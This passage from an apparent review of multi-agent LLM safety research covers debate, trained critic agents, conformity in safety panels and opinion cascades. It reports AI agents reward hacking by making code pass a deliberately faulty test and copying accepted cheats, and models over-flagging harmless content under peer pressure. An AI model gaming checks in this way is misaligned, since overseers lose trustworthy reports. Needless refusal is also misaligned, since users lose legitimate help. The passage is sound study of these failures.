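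Every request in HarmBench is harmful, so a falling unsafe rate could also mean that the agents had learned to refuse more requests of any kind. Asad and colleagues checked for this with trivia questions and harmless requests. Agents with memory answered the trivia questions about as accurately as before and still refused few of the harmless requests.

### One model with the same amount of computation

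A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, so it should be compared with a single model given a similar amount of compute. On questions with known right answers, the single model usually does at least as well. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four tasks. Debate lost this advantage when compared with a majority vote over nine independent answers, which beat it by 2.3 points on one task.

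*PACE* (2026) discusses experiments by Tran and Kiela on questions that take several steps to answer. They gave debate and a single model the same number of thinking tokens, the fragments of text a model produces while reasoning. With 100 tokens, debate led by 7.7 percentage points, although a limit that small cut off the reasoning of both. With 500 tokens, the single model led by about one point, and with 1,000 to 10,000 it led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

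In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate among ten copies of a small model with ten copies that each revised their answers alone. Debate was no more accurate, partly because agents switched away from correct answers, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens were input. On hard arithmetic, debating Qwen agents wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem, nearly the same as those revising alone, but read about 15,800 compared with 3,100. The agents were right more often after reading reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading their peers' work on the same problem (58.8%).

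The comparison is closer for harmful answers. Asad and colleagues had each model in the second trio write five independent answers to every HarmBench request, which took more tokens per agent than the debate with a Socratic agent. On average, 42.7% of these answers were unsafe, compared with 28.9% in the debate. Drawing more independent answers doesn't change the average, so these figures are little help in judging the effect of extra computation. A more informative comparison is with a hypothetical perfect selector that picks a safe answer whenever one of the five is safe. It would leave 29.7% of requests with an unsafe answer, about the same as the debate.

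Self-critique with written rules, in which a model revises its own answer several times using principles that people have written, was a stronger alternative to debate. On HarmBench, it produced unsafe answers 15.4% of the time in the first trio and 8.3% in the second, compared with 21.0% and 28.9% for the Socratic debate without memory. On CoSafe, its rates were 8.1% and 11.2%, worse than both the debate and a single answer. Written rules seem to help a lot when the harm is explicit, while questions from another agent may help more when the harm emerges over a conversation.

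Asad and colleagues also gave self-critique extra rounds until it had written about as many tokens as the debaters, and reported that debate still performed better. Qwen needed up to nine revisions to approach what debate achieved in three rounds. Their budget counted only the tokens the agents wrote. Debaters also have to read each other's answers, so debate probably used more computation than the budget counted.

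Debate may help more with harmful requests than with arithmetic because the right response is easier to copy. An agent can adopt a peer's refusal without working out anything new, but when a peer reports a different sum, the agent still has to find out which of them made the mistake. Copying a refusal is only useful if the request is harmful, so a good test should also count needless refusals.

### Training an author and a critic together

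In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both unsafe answers and needless refusals, and trained two agents to reduce them together. Both agents began as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so neither started with a stronger partner. The conversation agent drafts an answer. The feedback agent reasons about the draft, marks whether it is unsafe or needlessly refuses, and writes advice. If it marks either fault, the conversation agent sees the advice but not the reasoning, and revises once. Otherwise the draft goes to the user unchanged.

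During training, another language model judged the answers. The conversation agent earned 1 for an answer that was neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 for any other. The feedback agent earned a reward for improvement, equal to the revised answer's reward minus the draft's. Advice that turned a bad draft into a good answer therefore earned 1. The full reward was:

feedback reward = α × improvement × correct marks + λ × correct marks + γ × valid format

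"Correct marks" is 1 if the feedback agent's marks match the judge's and 0 otherwise, and "valid format" is 1 if the software can read the feedback agent's output. The constants α, λ and γ set the weight of each part. The researchers first trained only the feedback agent, then trained both agents together with λ set to zero. By then few drafts had faults, so the feedback agent might otherwise have learned to mark everything as fine.

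The second stage does not penalise the feedback agent for spoiling a good answer. The agent can spoil one only after wrongly marking it as faulty, and a wrong mark sets the improvement term to zero, so the agent loses nothing compared with leaving the answer alone. This may be why it intervened on 43% of a set of harmless but sensitive requests after the second stage, up from 30% before, even though the conversation agent had become much less likely to refuse them.

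The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers on three sets of adversarial requests and of needless refusals on two sets of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Original model with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| One model trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| One model trained alone, with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
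| Two agents, neither trained further | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Two agents, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| Two agents trained together | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The filter made answers safer but increased needless refusals, because it replaces a whole answer with a refusal when it finds a problem. The trained pair reduced unsafe answers from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, and reduced refusals from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

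Training explains nearly all of the reduction in needless refusals, since one model trained alone with the same reward came within a percentage point of the pair. The feedback agent mattered more for safety. Training it while leaving the conversation agent unchanged cut unsafe answers from 13.4% to 5.1%. An untrained feedback agent roughly halved both needless refusals and unsafe answers, but the comparison did not include an untrained model revising alone, so some of that gain may have come from the second attempt.

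The content of the advice mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained conversation agent a standard sentence based on the judge's verdict on its draft, the agent still gave unsafe answers 7.0% of the time and refused needlessly 16.6% of the time. After refusing a harmless request, a model apparently needs a reason to answer it, and often still refuses if told only that it was overcautious.

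On everyday requests unrelated to safety, the trained feedback agent also intervened less often, 6.7% of the time compared with 42.6% for the untrained one. The conversation agent's general abilities barely changed.

The judge is the weak point, as in Asad and colleagues' work. The same language model's verdicts determined both agents' rewards, so if that model failed to detect some kind of harm, training would reward the author for producing it and the critic for not flagging it. The feedback agent's marks matched the judge's on only 70% of the WildJailbreak requests and 61% of the OR-Bench ones. Some of the disagreements may reflect independent judgement, but a disagreement is at least as likely to be the feedback agent's mistake.

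### Telling agents to protect each other

An operator could instead instruct the agents to oppose harmful behaviour. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tested this in simulated conversations and described a reversal that he calls "alignment backfire". Ten agents played residents of a closed facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the scenario escalated from social friction to sexual coercion, punishment of those who resisted, and enforced silence. Some agents received an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. The other agents could not tell which ones had received it.

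In the first study, with 150 runs, Fukui varied the number of instructed agents from none to all ten. As the number rose, his index of "collective pathology" fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. A second study covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs. Eight languages showed the expected improvement, while the other eight worsened or showed no clear effect. When he repeated the English and Japanese comparison with three model families, the English improvement appeared in all of them, but the Japanese reversal did not.

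The index is a poor measure of real harm. It adds the share of messages containing private thoughts, which the software recognises by brackets or asterisks, to the share containing sexual keywords, then subtracts the share containing protective keywords. Each share is first converted to its distance from the average, in standard deviations. Private thoughts are not harmful in themselves. Fukui found that the keyword counts agreed well with manual labels on 200 messages, but they do not distinguish an agent that takes part in sexual coercion from one that names it to object.

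Other measurements from the same Japanese runs suggest the opposite. When the scenario enforced silence, 74% of agents refused if all had the instruction and 52% if none did. When it introduced forced intimacy, fully instructed Japanese groups refused 74% of the time and English ones only 37%. Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals appealed to the group and did not confront anyone. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the instruction causing more harm. The first study was also exploratory, with 15 runs for each combination of language and share of agents instructed. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the Japanese agents read the instruction in English or in translation, so a language mismatch might have contributed to the result.

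The wording of the objections is more useful evidence about peer correction. About 89% of protective messages in Japanese appealed to group harmony, with or without the instruction, compared with 41% in English. A message such as "Let's support each other" doesn't tell the agent doing the harm what to stop. English messages more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of procedure. Even so, fully instructed English groups went from refusing 37–75% of the time early in the coercion to 11% in turn 12 and 2% in turn 13, when the scenario called for concrete decisions. They still said they were opposed in principle, but they went along with what the authority figure wanted.

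## Experiments on language models that yield to the majority

To test whether models can accept good objections and resist bad ones, researchers have exposed them to peers that disagree and recorded which answers the models changed. Most of these experiments used questions with known answers or matters of opinion, though one used safety verdicts.

### Why harmful revisions are hard to block

An agent makes a harmful revision when it drops a right answer under peer influence, and a beneficial one when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Ideally, a software filter would block harmful revisions and allow beneficial ones. Hu (2026) proves in *One Axis, No Brake* that such a filter can be no better than the model's ability to tell whether its first answer was right.

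The proof considers only questions on which the model changed its answer, and assumes that each has one right answer:

1. If the first answer was right, the new one differs from it and must be wrong, so the revision is harmful.
2. If the first answer was wrong, the model had no right answer to lose, so the revision is not harmful.
3. A revision is therefore harmful exactly when the first answer was right.
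4. A filter that picks out harmful revisions also picks out the questions that the model first answered correctly, so the two tasks are equally hard.

In the second case, the new answer may also be wrong. Hu counts a change from one wrong answer to another as beneficial although it gains nothing, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The same reasoning applies to safety verdicts. Suppose an agent flags a reply as harmful, then withdraws the flag because its peers disagree. The software would need the correct verdict on the reply to decide whether to block the withdrawal, but that verdict is what the agents were trying to reach.

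Hu measured how well models can judge their own answers. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read how many peers had chosen a different option, and answered again. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After reading that three peers had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

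Hu then looked for a signal that separates right first answers from wrong ones, such as the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer or its internal activations. A signal's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is useless. Across six model families, the best signals had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.89. At 0.72, which was about average, a signal scores the wrong answer higher than the right one in 28% of pairs.

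Larger models were not clearly better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.78, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Combining several signals did not help either. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than guessing. One filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

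Hu also shifted the models' internal activations along a direction associated with being right. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but over the practical range, harmful and beneficial revisions increased or decreased together. The six remedies for conformity described in the first section involved the same trade-off.

### How groups settle on a wrong answer

In another experiment, groups of 6 to 24 agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own three times. Groups that started mostly right on a TruthfulQA question reached a correct consensus 71–100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0–32% for groups that started mostly wrong. On ARC, the figures were 94–100% and 0–36%.

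A group can recover even if fewer than half of its members start out right, because the others may disagree among themselves. Suppose a share p of the agents is right, and a share μ of the wrong agents agree on the most common wrong answer. The right answer has more votes than this rival when p > μ(1 − p), or equivalently when:

p > μ / (1 + μ)

Hu found that about 61% of the wrong agents shared an answer (μ ≈ 0.61), so the right answer leads if at least 38% of the agents start with it. Hu's own formula also weights votes by confidence and puts the threshold at 36–39%, depending on the model, which is close to where the outcomes changed. If only 30% of the wrong agents shared an answer, the 38% threshold would fall to 23%. Correlated errors therefore make it harder for a discussion to recover, as well as reducing the value of a vote.

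Hu tested several obvious ways to rescue the groups, and none worked:

- **More agents.** Groups of 24 did no better than groups of 6.
- **Mixed models.** On TruthfulQA, mixed groups were right 60–66% of the time, while their best members were right 71–77% of the time. The mixed groups also did worse than their best members on ARC. However, an operator may not know in advance which member is best.
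- **A correct minority.** The majority outvoted it 71–100% of the time, although each run had only 5 to 21 questions that could test this.

In a simulation, a filter for harmful revisions would have needed an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent the collapse. At an AUROC of 0.89, the best score Hu measured, groups still settled on a wrong answer for 41% of the hardest questions.

A panel that unanimously chose the wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel. This resembles Asch's experiments, in which people resisted a wrong majority more easily when they had one ally. Software that summarises a discussion for its agents should therefore include any dissent. This may help an agent keep its right answer, but the agent can still be outvoted.

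The results are limited because the group experiments used only multiple-choice questions and most of the models were small and open-weight. Models were also poor judges of their own answers on two sets of mathematics problems without answer options, with AUROCs of 0.58–0.85, but Hu did not test groups on these problems.

In the tests of individual models, peers also voted without giving arguments, which matters more for peer correction. A peer that points to a faulty line of code lets the author check that line instead of relying on its confidence in its first answer. Hu accepts that retrieved evidence, tools and independent verifiers can help for this reason.

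### Wrong peers and safety verdicts

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models conform to their peers when judging harmful content. Six small open-weight models judged whether items from six datasets were safe or unsafe. Most of the datasets covered harmful requests or replies, and others covered toxic dialogue and everyday ethics. Each model judged each item alone, then again after reading messages from six simulated peers, which either all gave the wrong verdict or all abstained. The models formed a panel, which flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six did.

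| Error | Peers abstain: average model | Peers abstain: panel | Peers are wrong: average model | Peers are wrong: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless item flagged | 56.5% | 43.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Harmful item missed | 8.2% | 6.3% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

When the peers wrongly called harmless content unsafe, the panel flagged every harmless item, including the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" All six models had called that question safe when judging it alone. Voting made the result worse because the wrong message had reached every reviewer before the vote, and the majority outvoted the few that had resisted it.

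The peers were much less effective at making harmful content look safe. When a model disagreed with its peers, it switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time if they said "unsafe", but to "safe" only 17% of the time if they said "safe". This suggests that peer pressure is less likely to make models miss harm, but a panel that flags everything is useless, and operators would probably start ignoring it or switch it off.

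A claim of authority could still lead some models to accept harmful content. When a single "senior reviewer" called harmful content safe, Qwen2.5-7B dropped 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B dropped 76%, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B dropped none. Newer models were not reliably more resistant to wrong peers. In a smaller test on harmless items, depending on the dataset, GPT-4.1 mini switched to "unsafe" in 8–20% of cases and the later GPT-5.4 mini in 12–58%.

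Judging again with peers present also had a large effect. The average model flagged 36% of harmless items when alone and 57% after six peers had abstained, so the table's comparison understates how much the whole procedure changed the verdicts. Later telling one model to think independently restored only 44% of the shifted verdicts. These results support Reid and colleagues' advice to hide the other agents' answers until each agent has committed to its own.

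Models sometimes resist the majority. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave models simple perceptual questions and a unanimous wrong majority, as Asch had done with people. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B almost never conformed. GPT-OSS-120B conformed often when the prompt named the experiment, but almost never otherwise. But Llama 3.1 8B readily followed wrong peers in Hu and Qu's tests, so a model's resistance on questions with an obvious answer is weak evidence of how it will behave as a safety reviewer. If a model recognises a test, its answers may reflect what it learned about conformity in training rather than how it usually behaves.

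### Debate compared with a vote

Peer influence can push a group towards the truth or away from it, and one simple mathematical model predicts that these effects cancel out on average. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, represent an agent's belief as weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round of debate, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

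Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong ones, so it has a 60% chance of being right. It reads five answers, each also 60% likely to be right. On average, it adds 3 to the right answer and 2 to the wrong ones. The weights become 6 and 4, so its chance of being right is still 60%.

In general, let S be the agent's total weight, p its probability of being right and n the number of answers it reads. If those answers are right with an average probability of p, the expected probability after the round is:

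(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Any one debate may still drift towards the right or wrong answer, but the average over many debates stays the same.

The result depends on two assumptions. The agent's peers must, on average, be as likely to be right as the agent itself, which holds for identical agents that all read each other's answers. Agents must also respond in proportion to the number of votes, without giving extra weight to good reasons. Debate can raise accuracy if right answers usually come with more convincing arguments, or lower it if models find a common misconception more convincing.

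Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on seven tasks, using five copies of a small model. Each debate also ended in a majority vote, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting agents read each other's answers before voting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B, all tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, all tasks | Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
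| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 | 81.4 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 | 99.0 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 | 67.0 |

Reading each other's answers probably makes the agents' mistakes more alike, which could explain why debate lost much of the benefit of voting. But it doesn't explain why debating Qwen agents did worse on arithmetic than a single agent. In that case, wrong answers must have influenced the agents more than right ones did, which the martingale model rules out.

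Debate improved greatly when the software locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it. Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but this method needs the answer key. Choi and colleagues also tried methods that don't need the key, in which agents kept an answer that matched the majority or sometimes adopted the majority's answer. These rules raised accuracy to about 75–76%, slightly below the accuracy of a vote without debate.

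Debate can do better when some of the model's assumptions don't hold. When Choi and colleagues gave agents different professional roles, debate scored 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for a vote. Hu cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that debate helped when agents started with diverse answers and their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Hu also cites Sheffer and colleagues, who found that discussion helped groups that included people, but not groups made up only of models.

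The assumption of proportional influence also seems to fail for safety verdicts, since Hu and Qu's models switched to "unsafe" far more readily than to "safe". A similar bias towards refusal may partly explain why debate made answers safer in Asad and colleagues' experiments.

### Tipping points in group opinion

If agents are disproportionately likely to choose the majority option, a small lead can grow until nearly all of them agree. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, describes an experiment in which each agent started with one of two meaningless options, saw the choices of all the others and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree.

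Most models tended to pick the more popular option. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. Neither option was right or harmful, so the study measured coordination rather than error.

The follow-up work is more relevant to safety. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly political but some trivial, such as pizza versus pasta. In most runs, 50 agents took turns choosing an opinion after seeing everyone else's.

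Let m be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold opinion B, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers found that an S-shaped curve described the agents' choices well:

chance of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, steeply in the middle and slowly at the ends. A group's opinion stops drifting when m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is 1 or less, this happens at only one value of m, on the side the model leans towards. If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, the group can also settle on the opposite side.

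For example, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A about 69% of the time. But if fewer than about 28% of the group hold A at the start, the group tends to move towards B until about 94% hold it. Each agent is still biased towards A, but the influence of the majority outweighs that bias.

By this measure, groups could get stuck on the side they didn't lean towards for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. Larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more strongly, though the difference was large in only one of three families.

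The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents converted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was stronger, the group returned to its original view. For some pairs, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough to change the group's opinion. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small minority on a forum could have the same effect by posting more often than everyone else.

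News coverage made this work sound more dangerous. In the PsyPost article *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) wrote that follow-up studies suggested models can adopt "unsafe values". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* contains no separate test of unsafe values. It calls a group misaligned when the group settles on the opposite of the model's own leaning, even on whether pizza is better than pasta. No agent was asked to write, approve or stop harmful content. The prompt also left out each agent's own previous opinion and any reasons for either side, so agents had little besides the majority to go on.

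Groups can also recover from this kind of pressure. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The main scenario was a borderline case with no right answer, and the prompt promised the agents points for matching their partner. The remaining agents dismissed the alert about 61% of the time when there were two attackers that always dismissed it, and about 68% of the time when there were five.

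The researchers then replaced six attackers with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, and the average dismissal rate returned close to its original level. They estimated that these agents responded to their peers too weakly to sustain a second stable opinion, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule one out. Together with the renewable energy case, this suggests that lock-in depends on the model and the question, so an operator would have to test both.

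Showing agents each other's reasons had mixed results. In one scenario, three attackers raised the dismissal rate by 21 percentage points when the honest agents' reasons were hidden, but had almost no effect when those reasons were visible. In another, agents that shared reasons dismissed more alerts even without attackers, and under attack they formed sustained majorities for dismissal sooner than agents that didn't share reasons.

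### A lying informant, and facts split among a group

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate why making agents more sceptical of each other would solve one problem and make another worse. Both measured wrong decisions, not harmful content.

In the first experiment, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. The listener could still identify the liar, because the false reports would eventually contradict honest ones.

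Anthropic compared each listener with two simple strategies, one that trusted every report and one that ignored the lying scout once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the better strategy. As the lying scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

The other experiment tested whether groups could use facts that only one member knew. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and voted for one. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models chose it only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

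The agents failed mainly at communicating, since a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Agents either did not share their private facts or did not press them once the group seemed to agree. Voting without discussion wouldn't have helped much, because each agent's initial evidence favoured the wrong option. Agents in cases like this need to exchange information, so the martingale model does not apply, because it treats messages as votes rather than evidence.

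A more sceptical listener would give less weight to a scout that contradicts the others, and would make better decisions when that scout is lying. But an equally sceptical member of a hiring group would give less weight to a colleague who disagrees with the consensus, even if that colleague has the decisive fact. Making agents more trusting would help the hiring group but make the listener easier to deceive.

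Agents could do better on both tasks by distinguishing disagreement about facts from disagreement about conclusions. The lying scout contradicts other scouts' reports about the same road. The colleague in the hiring group adds a fact that nobody else has and contradicts only the group's conclusion. A lone dissenter deserves suspicion if its facts conflict with several independent reports, but not merely because its conclusion is unpopular. Anthropic points out that human institutions make similar distinctions. For instance, courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

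Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, so a model can become better at resisting lies without starting to ignore useful dissent. For weaker models, an operator could require all agents to list their facts before any of them states a preference. That would bring out private facts, but it would also pass on a liar's claims, so the group would still need overlapping reports or an outside check to catch them.

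## Experiments on rule-breaking, warnings and collusion among agents

When several agents break the same rule, there are at least three possible explanations. They may be imitating each other, they may be colluding, or they may be copies of one model that reason identically and would have broken the rule independently. A peer's warning can interrupt imitation. It is less likely to help when agents reason identically, because the agents that should give the warning are making the same mistake. Colluding agents have a reason not to warn each other.

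### One faulty test and a rule against exploiting it

Vaid (2026) tested peer warnings directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where each agent was counted once per round it worked. About four in five ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test, while cheating agents made their code pass it. Such cheating is called reward hacking: passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.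 The experiments measured rule-breaking rather than harmful content.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. The software usually marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Because of the faulty test, it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nobody to imitate. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't read it. The agents appear to have reasoned identically, since many copies of one model separately took the sentence as permission.

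In later rounds, cheating spread mainly through imitation. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt its teammates too. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, a single accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna.

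Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The record gave agents a working method and a sign of approval, and both seem to have influenced them. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and agents often cited the acceptance as their reason. But most also copied the same cheat when the record labelled it as rejected. The agents showed little sign of collusion. They had no group interest to protect, and a chat message in which the cheater recommended its approach made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it).

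Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within one conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent may therefore remove most of the influence, but it also discards whatever else the agent had learned.

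### Early warnings and late rejections

In some experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

The same kind of warning had much less effect once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. The table compares results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

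| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Accepted cheat | 96% |
| Accepted cheat and a warning | 82% |
| Accepted cheat, then a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |
| Unlabelled cheat | 76% |
| Unlabelled cheat and one warning | 15% |
| Unlabelled cheat and two warnings | 2.5% |

The AI reviewer in the fourth row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the code also cheated. Each rejection blocked a submission but left its method in the record, where other agents could read it. Some of the 59 might have cheated anyway, and Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code from the record would have reduced cheating.

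In practice, this favours warning a team early over rejecting a cheat late. Vaid likewise concludes that a warning works before the system accepts a cheat and largely fails afterwards. However, the experiment behind this conclusion varied the label on the cheat, not the time of the warning, so it shows only that the system's approval outweighs a peer's objection. In a real team, an early warning has a chance to work because approval usually comes later. But if the system then accepts the cheat, even an early warning may lose much of its effect. An operator would need to fix the check that accepts the cheat as well as encourage warnings.

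A warning may also work mainly because of the information it contains. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record saying that the test was known to be faulty. Even when the cheat was marked as accepted, the note cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, though only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Agents may respond to an explanation of the fault whether it comes from a peer or the operator.

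Warnings were less effective in large groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents, a quarter of the network, submitted honest code. On the first problem, three rounds after cheating first appeared among the remaining agents, 30% of them were cheating if the honest agents had stayed silent, compared with 12% if the honest agents had posted warnings.

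The spread of cheating also depended on the problem. In the same networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

These experiments measured how agents respond to warnings but didn't test whether agents would give them unprompted. Vaid arranged for the honest agents to speak up, whereas agents in an ordinary team might notice the fault and say nothing. Claude's reports suggest that some models would give warnings without being told to. A natural next experiment would put Claude on a team with the models that cheat and test whether its reports change those models' behavior.

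### Keeping cheats out of view

Other work supports hiding a cheat from other agents once a reviewer has caught it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated on programming tests, then gave other agents examples of the cheating models' code from different tasks. With ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.

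This almost reverses the ranking in Vaid's experiments, where the OpenAI models cheated and a newer Claude did not. GPT-5.5 also looked less reliable after its first attempt at a task failed. When the software returned the test results and let it try again, it cheated on up to 30% of those tasks, depending on whose code it had been shown. A model's good behavior in one setup is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

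Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for cheating to spread. Suppose each agent reads k submissions that passed the tests, and a small share x of all such submissions are cheats. Then:

1. The chance that an agent's examples include a cheat is about kx.
2. After seeing one cheat, the agent submits a successful cheat with probability θ, so new cheats appear at a rate of about kxθ.
3. Agents that see no cheat pass the tests honestly with probability u.
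4. The share of cheats among the new passing submissions is therefore about kxθ/u.

Each round multiplies the share of cheats by:

R = kθ / u

Cheating grows from a small start if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For example, if agents read five submissions and have a 10% chance of copying a cheat, R is about 0.6 when they can solve 80% of the tasks honestly and 2 when they can solve only 25%. R is higher on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

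Across all the tasks, honest work generally reduced the share of cheating, but on hard tasks cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left the chain. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased. Code comments justifying the cheating also became more common and more persuasive as agents copied from each other.

The formula also suggests how a reviewer affects the spread of cheating. If the reviewer removes a share c of the cheats and wrongly removes a share w of the honest work before anyone else reads them, R is multiplied by (1 − c)/(1 − w). A reviewer that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly rejects 20% of honest work would cut R from 2 to 0.25, and the cheating would die out. This works only if the rejected code is hidden from other agents. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly everything, but other agents could still read what it had rejected.

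Real reviewers came close to this standard in some cases. Every reviewing model that Hu and colleagues tested reduced the number of cheats that reached the final product. Several let almost none through, though even these rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers approved more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the automated test. A machine's approval also worsened the judgement of the workers in Vaid's study. A reviewer should probably judge the code before it sees the test result.

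News of a punishment can also deter agents. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time. When the prompt added that another company had been fined, it chose one 92% of the time. News that a peer had escaped an audit reduced compliance significantly in two of the twelve models.

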